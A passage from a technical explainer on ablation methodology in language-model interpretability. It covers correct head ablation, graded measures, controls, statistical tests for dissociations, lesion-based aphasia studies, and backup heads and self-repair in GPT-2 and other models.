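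Huang targeted copying and used arithmetic to check whether the heads that mattered for copying also mattered for another task. A copying prompt lists four random words and then repeats the first three, as in "river green stone table. river green stone", which should be followed by "table". An arithmetic prompt is a sum such as "Q: 7+12=". Huang set one head at a time to zero, so some of the damage may come from the zeros themselves.

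### Verify the intervention

Huang started from existing code that was supposed to switch off one head. In GPT-2 small, each head computes 64 numbers at each position, so the 12 heads in a layer compute 768. The vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream also has 768 numbers, so the two are easy to confuse. The code set a block of 64 numbers in the attention layer's final output to zero, as if that block belonged to one head.

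By that point the layer has already mixed the heads together. An equation in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the mixing step as a sum, which for GPT-2 small is:

attention output = *h*₁*W*₁ + *h*₂*W*₂ + … + *h*₁₂*W*₁₂

Here *h*₁ is the 64 numbers from the first head, and *W*₁ is a matrix that turns them into a vector of 768 numbers. Setting *h*₁ to zero before the multiplication removes the first head's whole contribution. Setting 64 of the final 768 numbers to zero removes what all 12 heads contributed to those 64, but keeps what the first head contributed to the other 704.

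An invented layer with two heads shows how different the results can be. Head A computes 3, head B computes 1, and the layer returns two numbers, A + B and A − B:

| What the code does | First number (A + B) | Second number (A − B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Sets head A to zero before the mixing | 1 | −1 |
| Sets the first returned number to zero | 0 | 2 |

The layer would also return the last row if A were 1 and B were −1. So the faulty code has kept a third of head A's signal and reversed head B's, instead of removing head A.

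Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The damage scores from the faulty code were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same thing happened in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads (correlation 0.001). The faulty code still changed the model's output and produced a ranking of heads, so a researcher could easily have missed the error.

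A few code tests can catch this problem. Huang's tests confirm that the intervention zeroes exactly the intended head's numbers before the mixing step, that it leaves every other number there unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output exactly. The recipe in *The Hook System*, a guide to the TransformerLens interpretability library, avoids the problem by zeroing a head while each head's numbers are still separate.

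### Choose a graded measure

GPT-2 small continued 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the arithmetic prompts. Accuracy is a poor measure of damage in both cases. Arithmetic accuracy is already zero, so it cannot fall whatever the researcher cuts. Copying accuracy falls only if the damage is severe enough to make the model rank another word above the right one.

Huang therefore measured log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Its unit is the nat. A loss of 1 nat divides the probability by *e* (about 2.72), a loss of 0.69 nats halves it, and a loss of 0.1 nats lowers it by about 10%. Logit differences are also in nats, but log-probability compares the right answer with every possible continuation, not just one alternative.

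On copying, the average log-probability was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. The right word was nearly always the model's top prediction, and its probability could often fall somewhat without changing that. On arithmetic, the average was −7.44 nats, or about 1 chance in 1,700.

A floor is especially misleading in a test for dissociation because it can make a damaged task look spared. Judging from Huang's figures, cutting one of the five heads chosen for copying lowered the log-probability of the right sum by 0.27 nats on average, which reduced its probability by about a quarter. Accuracy on arithmetic was 0.0% before the cut, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy could have reported that the cut did not affect arithmetic.

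Accuracy near the floor can also hide damage to the target task. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Yongzhong Xu tested a version of the copying task on OLMo 1B, which got only 1% of the prompts right. Cutting five heads together lowered that to 0.25%, a difference of 15 prompts in 2,000. The logit of the right answer fell much more clearly, from 2.56 to 0.99. Its log-probability also fell, by 1.85 nats, which shows that the logits didn't all just fall by the same amount, since that would have left the probabilities unchanged.

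Accuracy can distort the interaction between two cuts too. Suppose that the right answer leads its closest rival by 3 and that cutting either A or B reduces the lead by 2:

| Condition | Logit difference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing cut | 3 | Right |
| A cut | 1 | Right |
| B cut | 1 | Right |
| Both cut | −1 | Wrong |

The two effects add up, so the interaction in logit difference is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. If answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, however, the interaction is −1, the same as if either part were enough for the task. A double cut that ruins accuracy when neither single cut lowered it is therefore good evidence of redundancy only if the single cuts also left the graded score almost unchanged. Near a floor, the error is positive instead. If accuracy starts at 30% and each single cut lowers it by 25 points, the double cut can lower it by at most 30, so the interaction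 must be at least +20 points.

### Fix the selection before testing

Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, ranked the heads on one half and measured the top five on the other. This avoids what Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call circular analysis, in which a researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck had little effect on the choice of heads. However, both halves used the same kind of prompt, and the heads might not matter for other kinds of copying.

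The number of prompts should also be set in advance. A researcher who checks the result after every 50 prompts and stops as soon as it looks significant will too often find effects that aren't real. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), interpretability researchers often change their test prompts and look for counterexamples as results come in. The paper proposes error estimates that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. A simpler solution, which Huang used for a second run, is to commit to a number of prompts and report the result whatever it is.

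### Compare with matched controls

On the new prompts, cutting one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. To find out whether that was unusual, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 sets that replaced each chosen head with a different one from the same layer:

| Heads cut, one at a time | Average loss on copying (nats) | Fall in the right word's probability | Range of the middle 90% of sets (nats) |
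|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | 34% | – |
| Random sets | 0.029 | 3% | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 5% | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets did as much damage as the chosen heads. Huang calculated *p*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the chosen heads were no different from the controls, as follows:

*p* = (number of control sets that match or exceed the chosen set + 1) ÷ (number of control sets + 1)

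This gives 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.001, against each kind of control, which is the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. Xu used only five control sets, for which the lowest possible value is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. Xu instead reported how many standard deviations separated the chosen heads from the controls. That score can be inflated when five controls happen to lie very close together, and Xu attributes one score of 36 standard deviations to this.

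Matching by layer was sensible because four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, and damage there can affect every later layer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes "universal heads" that many tasks depend on, which are mostly in the first two layers of Llama and Qwen models. When Bair and colleagues cut one in the second layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's average score fell by 81 points on maths, 63 on coding and 38 on general tests. It often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems, and on coding problems it kept writing the same function for detecting prime numbers, regardless of the question.

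Such a head would easily beat controls from its own layer, most of which are ordinary heads. Passing Huang's two comparisons therefore shows that a head is unusually important for copying, but not that it is specific to copying.

Heads in the same layer can also differ in ways that affect how much damage a cut does. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), cutting one head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as cutting control heads with similarly strong activity, but only 1.2 times as much as cutting heads with output matrices of similar size. Much of the extra damage in the first comparison may therefore reflect how strongly the head can write to the residual stream. Controls matched for severity, which are useful in the search for backups, are stricter still.

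Another control is a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on such a network, because anything it finds there cannot be the result of training. The paper calls this a low bar. A network that has learned nothing cannot copy words, so finding a stronger effect in the trained network is only weak evidence about what each of its heads does.

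Controls for a double cut take more work. Huang got all 2,000 control sets without running the model again, by averaging the effects already measured for single heads. Averaging doesn't work for double cuts because the two heads may interact. The right controls are other pairs of heads, and the researcher has to run each pair through all the conditions to measure how large an interaction two arbitrary heads produce.

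### Test the difference between tasks

To show a dissociation, the cuts that caused a loss of 0.412 nats on copying must also do less harm to a different task. Huang measured this by subtracting the loss on arithmetic from the loss on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and averaged 0.011 for random sets, but about 8% of the random sets scored at least as high as the chosen heads (*p* = 0.078). Huang then repeated the test with 500 prompts per task instead of 200, which should have made a real difference easier to detect. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and more than a quarter of the random sets had a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.274).

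Ablating the heads that Huang chose still affected copying 14 times as much as ablating random heads. These heads therefore matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but they may matter about as much for other things. If they were proposed as one half of a double dissociation, the proposal would fail here.

The same procedure gave a much clearer result in DistilGPT2. Ablating the chosen heads raised the loss by 0.586 nats on copying but only about 0.09 on arithmetic, and no random set of heads produced as large a difference (*p* = 0.001). But arithmetic was a poor control because neither model could do it. When a model already gives the right sum almost no probability, a small further drop doesn't show that an ability survived. A better control would be a task the model does well, such as choosing "are" after "The keys to the old cabinet".

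It is tempting to skip the difference and test each task separately. If the loss is significant on one task and not on the other, the cut seems specific. These invented results for head A, from the earlier name and verb tasks, show why that is wrong:

| | Loss after cutting A (nats) | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Verb task | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

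The standard error is the typical size of the error from testing a limited number of prompts. The tasks use different prompts, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference between the two losses is √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17. Only the loss on names is significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05, but a difference this large between the losses would arise by chance about half the time if the cut harmed both tasks equally. The 95% confidence interval for the loss on verbs runs from about −0.06 to 0.42 nats, so the cut may have harmed verbs more than names.

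Suppose the researcher tests 16 times as many prompts and gets the same average losses. The standard error for each task shrinks to 0.03, and both losses become clearly significant. Someone comparing only whether each loss is significant would change the conclusion from "specific to names" to "harms both", although the measured losses haven't changed. The direct test gives a difference of 0.12 nats with a standard error of 0.04 (*p* = 0.005), so head A matters more for names but also matters for verbs. To claim that the cut spared verbs, the researcher should decide beforehand how small a loss is negligible, perhaps 0.05 nats, and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

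Two effects can have very different *p* values without differing significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows this for *p* values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two experiments with the same design. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) found 157 articles in leading journals in which the researchers needed to compare two effects directly. In 79 of them, the researchers at least once compared only whether each effect was significant. One of the paper's invented examples closely resembles an ablation study. In it, damage to one brain area significantly slows animals in a maze, damage to two neighbouring areas does not, and the researchers conclude that the first area has a specific role in spatial memory.

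Neuropsychologists face the same problem with single patients. They conventionally diagnose a dissociation when a patient scores below the normal range on one task and within it on another. *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies* (2005) simulated patients who were equally impaired on both tasks and found that this rule very often led to a false diagnosis of dissociation. Also requiring an abnormally large difference between the two scores reduced the error rate to an acceptable level.

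A double dissociation that meets Shallice's stricter standard needs two direct tests, each comparing cut A with cut B on one task. Both cuts run on the same prompts within each task, so the researcher can subtract one cut's loss from the other's on each prompt and test whether the average difference is above zero. This removes much of the variation between easy and hard prompts, which the separate standard errors would include.

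The prompts also have to be independent. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against counting repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people. Similarly, 200 prompts made by putting different names into five sentences may tell a researcher little more about new sentences than five prompts would. Averaging the results for each sentence and treating the sentences as the units of analysis is safer, though it usually requires many more than five sentences.

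## Double ablations carried out on language models

The closest counterpart to Magendie's experiment in a language model is probably Feucht and colleagues' test of their two copying routes, in which they ablated one set of attention heads at a time.

The idea came from research on reading. A person can read a word aloud by sounding out its letters, or by recognising the whole word and recalling how to say it. In 1966 the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a man with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He grasped the meaning but could not sound out the letters, a condition known as deep dyslexia. People with surface dyslexia, by contrast, can read a word only by sounding it out.

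### Finding the two sets of heads

Language models often split a word into tokens that mean nothing by themselves. The bird name "waxwing" can become "w", "ax" and "wing". Feucht and colleagues call the heads that copy these tokens token heads, and the heads that copy whole words concept heads.

The search for concept heads used activation patching. The clean prompt has a line of random tokens ending in "waxwing", then a second line that repeats the random tokens and stops after "w", so the next token should be "ax". The corrupted prompt has different tokens in its first line, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. One head's output from the clean run, taken at the last random token of the second line, just before "waxwing" begins, was inserted into the corrupted run. A head that copies only the next token would supply "w", which the prompt already contains, so if the probability of "ax" goes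 up, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

concept copying score = average rise in the probability of a word's second token

token copying score = average rise in the probability of the first token in a random sequence

They scored all 1,024 heads in each of four models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The concept scores came from 1,024 names and phrases. The two rankings had few heads in common near the top.

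The individual effects were tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and its score was roughly ten times that of the runner-up. Researchers can use effects this small to rank heads, but they are weak evidence about whether the model needs any of them.

The heads' attention patterns gave some independent support. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into three tokens, its top token heads attend to the first piece and its top concept heads attend to the last piece, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word. Across the model's heads, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept copying score correlated with attention to a word's last token (0.44).

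### What each cut did

Most test prompts contained a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with the first nine answers filled in, and the model had to supply the tenth. For example, the first list might be in French and the second in English. In other versions, the second list contained synonyms, antonyms, capitalised words or an exact copy of the first, and one version used random tokens instead of words. Feucht and colleagues ran 1,024 prompts per task and counted an answer as right if its first token was right.

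They mean-ablated the top-ranked heads of one kind, in steps, using averages over 1,024 random documents. In Llama-2-7B the results were:

| Task | Token heads cut | Concept heads cut | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Survives | Not reported |
| Translation | Survives | Falls sharply | Not reported |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Survive | Fall sharply | Not reported |
| Copying English words | Survives | Survives | Not reported |
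| Putting words in capitals | Survives | Survives | Not reported |

"Survives" here means that accuracy stayed close to its original level over much of the range of heads cut, since cutting enough heads of either kind would eventually reduce accuracy on any task. The gap in accuracy between translation and nonsense copying was widest with 80 concept heads cut, about 8% of the total.

Removing the token heads harms nonsense copying more than removing the concept heads does, and the reverse is true for translation. This is a double dissociation, and it passes Shallice's test of comparing the two cuts within each task. The concept heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered, with many in late layers. If the earlier cut simply did more damage, it should also have harmed nonsense copying more, and it did not.

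The concept heads' contribution to translation is less clear. Feucht and colleagues also cut a third set, the function vector heads, which carry information about what task the model should do. Performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms again fell sharply, so a researcher with only the ablation results could have given both sets the same label. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head was also the highest-scoring function vector head.

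Patching distinguished the concept heads from the function vector heads. In one test, the source prompt was to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the receiving prompt was to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of the concept heads, the model still answered in Chinese but gave the word for "child". Inserting the outputs of the function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the language instead, and the model translated the original German word into English. This second effect was less reliable, and it failed with the Spanish–Italian and Japanese–Chinese prompts.

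### From copying to paraphrasing

Feucht and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. With its top 32 token heads cut, it paraphrased the sentence. "Comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines", "in many cases" became "many times", and "not without pleasure" disappeared. The poet's "fiery orb" moved earlier in the sentence. The paraphrase made sense and meant nearly the same thing as the original, much as "parrot" is a sensible but wrong reading of "canary".

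Llama-3-8B did something similar with code. The ablated model correctly rewrote a short Python loop, which collects every second item of a list, as a single line. None of the other three models produced a correct rewrite.

These are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose to ablate 32 heads because that number showed the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether. But the free text is a useful check on the accuracy scores, and the two are not entirely consistent. When asked to copy a whole list of English words, only the ablated Llama-3-8B did so, and it left off the numbers. Llama-2-7B wrote new sentences containing some of the words. OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of them.

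In the accuracy test, the prompt already contained nine answers, and the model had to produce only the first token of the tenth. The entry "survives" for English copying therefore means that the model can still find the right word when the prompt supplies the earlier answers. It may no longer be able to copy a list on its own.

### Where the separation is weaker

The pattern was much the same in Llama-3-8B, except that putting words in capitals seemed to depend on both sets of heads. In OLMo-2-7B, cutting the concept heads also reduced the copying of nonsense, which should not need those heads.

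Pythia-6.9B departed furthest from the prediction. Cutting its token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well as nonsense copying, but affected English copying and capitals fairly little. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of copying may be partly fused in this model because it trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion. Some of OLMo-2-7B's concept heads did score highly as token heads earlier in training, which would fit this idea, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B itself. Comparing four models that differ in many other ways cannot establish whether the amount of training explains the result.

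In a smaller test with 256 prompts per task, cutting the concept heads of Llama-2-7B did less harm to the translation of single-token French words. The separation was clearer for words of two or three tokens. This makes sense because copying a one-token word is nearly the same operation as copying its token.

Finally, some heads serve both functions. The third-ranked token head in Llama-2-7B also attends strongly to the ends of words, and in every model a few heads appear in the top 64 of both lists. OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B have more overlap among their highest-ranked heads than the Llama models do. Both ablations remove the shared heads, which makes the two conditions more alike. Overlap therefore cannot have created the double dissociation in Llama-2-7B, but it could help to explain why the dissociation is weaker in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

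### The missing double cut

Feucht and colleagues did not report cutting both sets of heads together. That test matters most for English copying, which survived each single cut. They take this to mean that either set can do the copying, and their project page describes the two kinds of head as working in parallel. That is plausible, but the single cuts would fit equally well if English copying depended mainly on some third set of heads, and then neither of the two sets would have to substitute for the other.

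Ablating both the token heads and the concept heads would test whether any other heads can copy English text. Copying should collapse if none can, and survive if a third set does it or backup heads take over.

Cutting 80 heads of each kind would remove up to 160, or about 16% of the model's heads, which might ruin copying for reasons unrelated to the two routes. Because the two lists overlap, the researcher would have to count the distinct heads in the double cut. A fair comparison would then cut the same number from the token list alone, from the concept list alone, and from the same layers at random, many times over. The researcher would also use the verb task, which should need neither route, to check whether the model still works.

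The same run could test whether single-token French words remain translatable without concept heads because token heads contribute. If so, removing the token heads as well should eliminate most of the remaining ability to translate these words. The additional cut should make little difference for longer words.

### Heads that respond to content and heads that respond to relations

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, also cut two sets of heads, but they sorted the heads by the information that affects them. Their prompts describe everyday events. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model must say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't change the answer, and neither should replacing the painting with another object.

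In practice, the object affects how well both people and models answer. The 142 human participants got 64% of such questions right when the object was a distant place such as Milwaukee, and 58% when it was something nearby. In a later set of prompts, 79% recognised that coffee on a table will get colder after someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the same answer for stew. Gemma 4 12B did poorly on many of the same questions, and its average scores across question types correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy.

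To find which heads produce this resemblance, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote six variants of every prompt. Three changed the relation and therefore the right answer, for example from "north of" to "south of", and three changed only irrelevant content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They estimated how much the logit difference would change if a head's output were replaced with its output on each variant. They classed heads as content-sensitive if the content changes had the larger effect, and as abstraction-sensitive if the relation changes did. They then set the outputs of increasing numbers of each kind to zero, up to half of all the heads in the model, and compared the results with those from zeroing random sets of the same size.

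The model's answers quickly became less like people's when content-sensitive heads were cut. The correlation with human accuracy was roughly 0.2 lower than after cutting abstraction-sensitive or random heads, and the gap was a little over 0.1 for 15 models combined. Cutting abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than cutting random ones.

The loss was selective, because removing the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers less like human ones, while removing the abstraction-sensitive heads largely did not. The models' preference for the right answer also fell most when the content-sensitive heads were removed. However, there was no second task on which the abstraction-sensitive heads mattered more. Researchers could look for a double dissociation by asking about the same relations between objects with invented names, so that knowledge of paintings and cities wouldn't help, and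 checking whether removing the abstraction-sensitive heads then does more harm.

The heads' layer positions may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and the random heads came from anywhere in the model. Ablating random heads from matching layers would test this. Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the result with new prompts that varied only in content, but they chose the heads again using variants of those prompts, so nobody has shown that the original heads' effects carry over to new prompts.

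### Lesions scored as aphasias

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, but often understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense, and have trouble understanding others. These two patterns, known to clinicians since the nineteenth century, seem at first to form a double dissociation, and several groups in 2026 tried to reproduce it by damaging language models.

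In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of patients' speech to train one copy of a model to imitate Broca's aphasia and another to imitate Wernicke's, and noted which units contributed most to the training in each case. They did this in OLMo and in OLMoE, a related model in which each layer has 64 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Then they disabled up to 2% of the units that scored highest for each type of aphasia and gave the damaged models a text version of a clinical test, the Western Aphasia Battery.

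Both targeted cuts lowered the test score more than random cuts of the same size did. In OLMoE, cutting the Wernicke units did more harm than cutting the Broca units. The score was the Aphasia Quotient, which combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a single number from 0 to 100. A model that had lost only comprehension could therefore get the same score as one that had lost only naming. The results show a selective loss, since the damage depended on which units were cut, but they cannot show opposite deficits.

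The evidence for two distinct types of breakdown consists of sample replies to the question "How are you today?" After the Broca cut, OLMoE gave a bare affirmation and OLMo became repetitive. After the Wernicke cut, the models produced fragments or went off topic. Separate results for the four parts of the test would have been much more informative. The method of choosing units also has a gap, since the units that change most when a model learns to imitate damaged speech are not necessarily the ones that normally prevent such speech.

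In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took five models of about a billion parameters and zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, either in the attention heads or in the MLP. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked more than 112,000 answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, invented words or getting stuck in a loop, and each symptom was recorded separately.

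Damage to attention and damage to MLP layers were about equally likely to cause at least one symptom (56.8% and 59.4% of answers). To compare the mixture of symptoms, Roll and colleagues treated the 21 rates as coordinates and measured the distance between the two profiles:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences in symptom rates)

The difference was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. Zeroing a matrix completely raised it to 8.05 points. The comparison included only lesions of the same severity in the same layer of the same model, and the difference persisted when answers were matched for length or for total number of symptoms.

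The symptom profiles of MLP and attention damage do differ, but only slightly and mostly in one direction. MLP damage more often made the meaning unclear (by 2.20 points), produced stock phrases (1.70) and sent the answer off topic (1.58). Together with three smaller differences, these account for about 96% of the squared distance between the profiles. Roll and colleagues describe attention damage as disproportionately affecting fluency and the sound structure of words, but the remaining 4% or so leaves less than 1 point for any symptom that attention damage caused more often. A double dissociation would require each kind of damage to cause some symptoms clearly more often than the other.

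The damaged models did not resemble patients very closely. Loops and repetition appeared in 43.4% of the models' answers but 10.9% of the human transcripts, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the answers and 45.2% of the transcripts. In a 7-billion-parameter model, disabling a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and MLP damage reappeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, which would make sense if a larger model has more ways to make up for a loss.

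*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) took a more aggressive approach, searching 11 models for the cut that produces a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary speech, types of aphasia, and gibberish that only a broken model produces. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter sandwich, and kept cutting heads until the classifier gave the answer more than a 50% chance of being the chosen type, such as Broca's aphasia. Then they restored every head they could without losing the effect.

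The search succeeded in 15 of 22 attempts for Broca's aphasia and 17 of 22 for Wernicke's. But the two sets of heads overlapped, which counts against two separable systems. The Broca and Wernicke sets for the same model and task typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and overall the overlap was three times what chance would produce. When cutting a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

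The same lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. The damaged models still did worse than the intact ones on short comprehension and repetition items, typically getting 4 of 15 right compared with 8.5. So the lesions caused general damage, and the search had found a set of heads whose removal happened to make one answer look like a particular disorder.

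The researchers got a much better separation by stimulation. They averaged a model's activations while it read transcripts from patients with each type of aphasia, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the residual stream of an intact model. Two experts then judged its answers to new prompts:

| Direction added | Answers at least one expert called Broca-like | Answers at least one expert called Wernicke-like |
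|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

Each direction produces its own type, even on prompts that weren't used to choose it. But like the convulsing muscles in Bell's experiment, this only shows what a signal can produce. A model trained on many kinds of text can presumably imitate a patient's speech, and making it do so doesn't show which of its parts are needed for ordinary grammar or meaning.

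Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used a dissociation to learn about people rather than models. They added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, which can name pictures, and compared its mistakes with those of 88 patients on the same 175 pictures. Many psychologists think that naming has two stages, one that selects a word by meaning and one that assembles its sounds. LLaVA has no stage for sounds, so Yang and colleagues predicted that the model and the patients would make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures, but would not agree on which pictures cause errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

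The results roughly matched the prediction. For six of eight types of response, the pictures that gave the model trouble also tended to give the patients trouble, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.50. For similar-sounding words and for invented words unrelated to the target, the correlations were 0.110 and 0.084, neither of them significant. The match was imperfect because the six included invented words that sound like the target. Also, finding that one correlation is significant and another is not doesn't show that the two differ. A rough calculation that treats the correlations as independent gives a p-value only just below the usual cutoff of 0.05 for the difference between 0.32 and 0.110, although the larger correlations differ from 0.110 more clearly.

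Under the four-condition design, the study has one kind of damage and several kinds of error. It shows that the model and the patients differ in their patterns of error. It has no second ablation that would produce errors of sound without errors of meaning, and by Yang and colleagues' own argument, LLaVA has nothing that could be ablated to produce that result.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the most direct test of the old clinical contrast between understanding and producing language. The researchers ablated one head, one attention layer or one MLP layer at a time and scored both abilities on graded scales. They controlled for severity using the average distance between the damaged and intact models' next-token predictions, a measure that favours neither ability. The design was careful, but neither of the two statistics was usable, and the researchers withdrew both. The first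 compared the loss of comprehension with the loss of production for each component, and its result depended on the units chosen for the two scales. The second pooled all the components to test whether the two losses went together, but it reflected a term that both scores contain. Comparing two ablations on one task at a time avoids the problem of units, but it requires a reason to compare those two ablations.

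## When another component makes up for the one removed

When a researcher ablates part of a language model, other components can make up for the loss. Researchers understand this best in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to choose between the names Mary and John.

### The indirect object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", its indirect object. A model can get this answer by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that does roughly this. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it directs the attention of later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the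 answer.

The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues gave each head the vector for a name and converted its output into token scores. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

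When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, although cutting these heads should have ruined the answer. Other heads then contributed more to the answer. The researchers used an arbitrary cutoff to pick eight of them, which they called backup name movers. Four behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

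Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Their prompts asked for facts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the correct next word is "baseball". They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

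They then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the answer, with every other component held fixed. The total effect also includes how later components respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because cutting a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output.

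In the examples that "The Hydra Effect" examines closely, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the cut, and late MLP layers that normally push down the leading answer did so less. For cuts in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect is named after the Hydra, a monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off, although the model still ends up weaker on average.

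McGrath and colleagues captured the difference between the two responses in a toy model. An earlier component normally passes on its input *u* as *x*, and a later component adds *f* to it, so the output is *y* = *x* + *f*. Cutting the earlier component sets *x* to 0. Two choices of *f* make the cut invisible in the output:

| | Later component adds | Output before the cut | Output after the cut |
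|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −*x* | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if *x* = *u*, otherwise *u* | *u* | *u* |

In erasure, the later component is already active before the cut and has nothing left to cancel afterward. In self-repair, it stays inactive until something fails. Its contribution rises by *u* after the cut in both cases, so a researcher who measures only the rise cannot distinguish erasure from self-repair.

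### Testing every head twice

Because cutting heads one at a time tends to miss backups, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured each head twice, with a chosen primary set of heads present and with that set removed:

growth = size of the head's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

To measure the size of an effect, they calculated how much cutting the head changed the logit of each token in the vocabulary. They then took the variance of those changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. A cut that adds the same amount to every logit therefore counts as having no effect. The method does not require the researcher to know the correct answer.

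Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and scored the other 141 heads on 96 prompts. Setting the name movers to zero lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Cutting them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

The direct contributions of the heads show where the compensation came from:

| Heads | Contribution to the logit difference, intact | With the name movers cut |
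|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The contribution of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups roughly tripled, rising by about 1.1. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about 1.2, so the labelled backups supplied only around half of the compensation.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the method's ranking recovered the eight documented backups. They used the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

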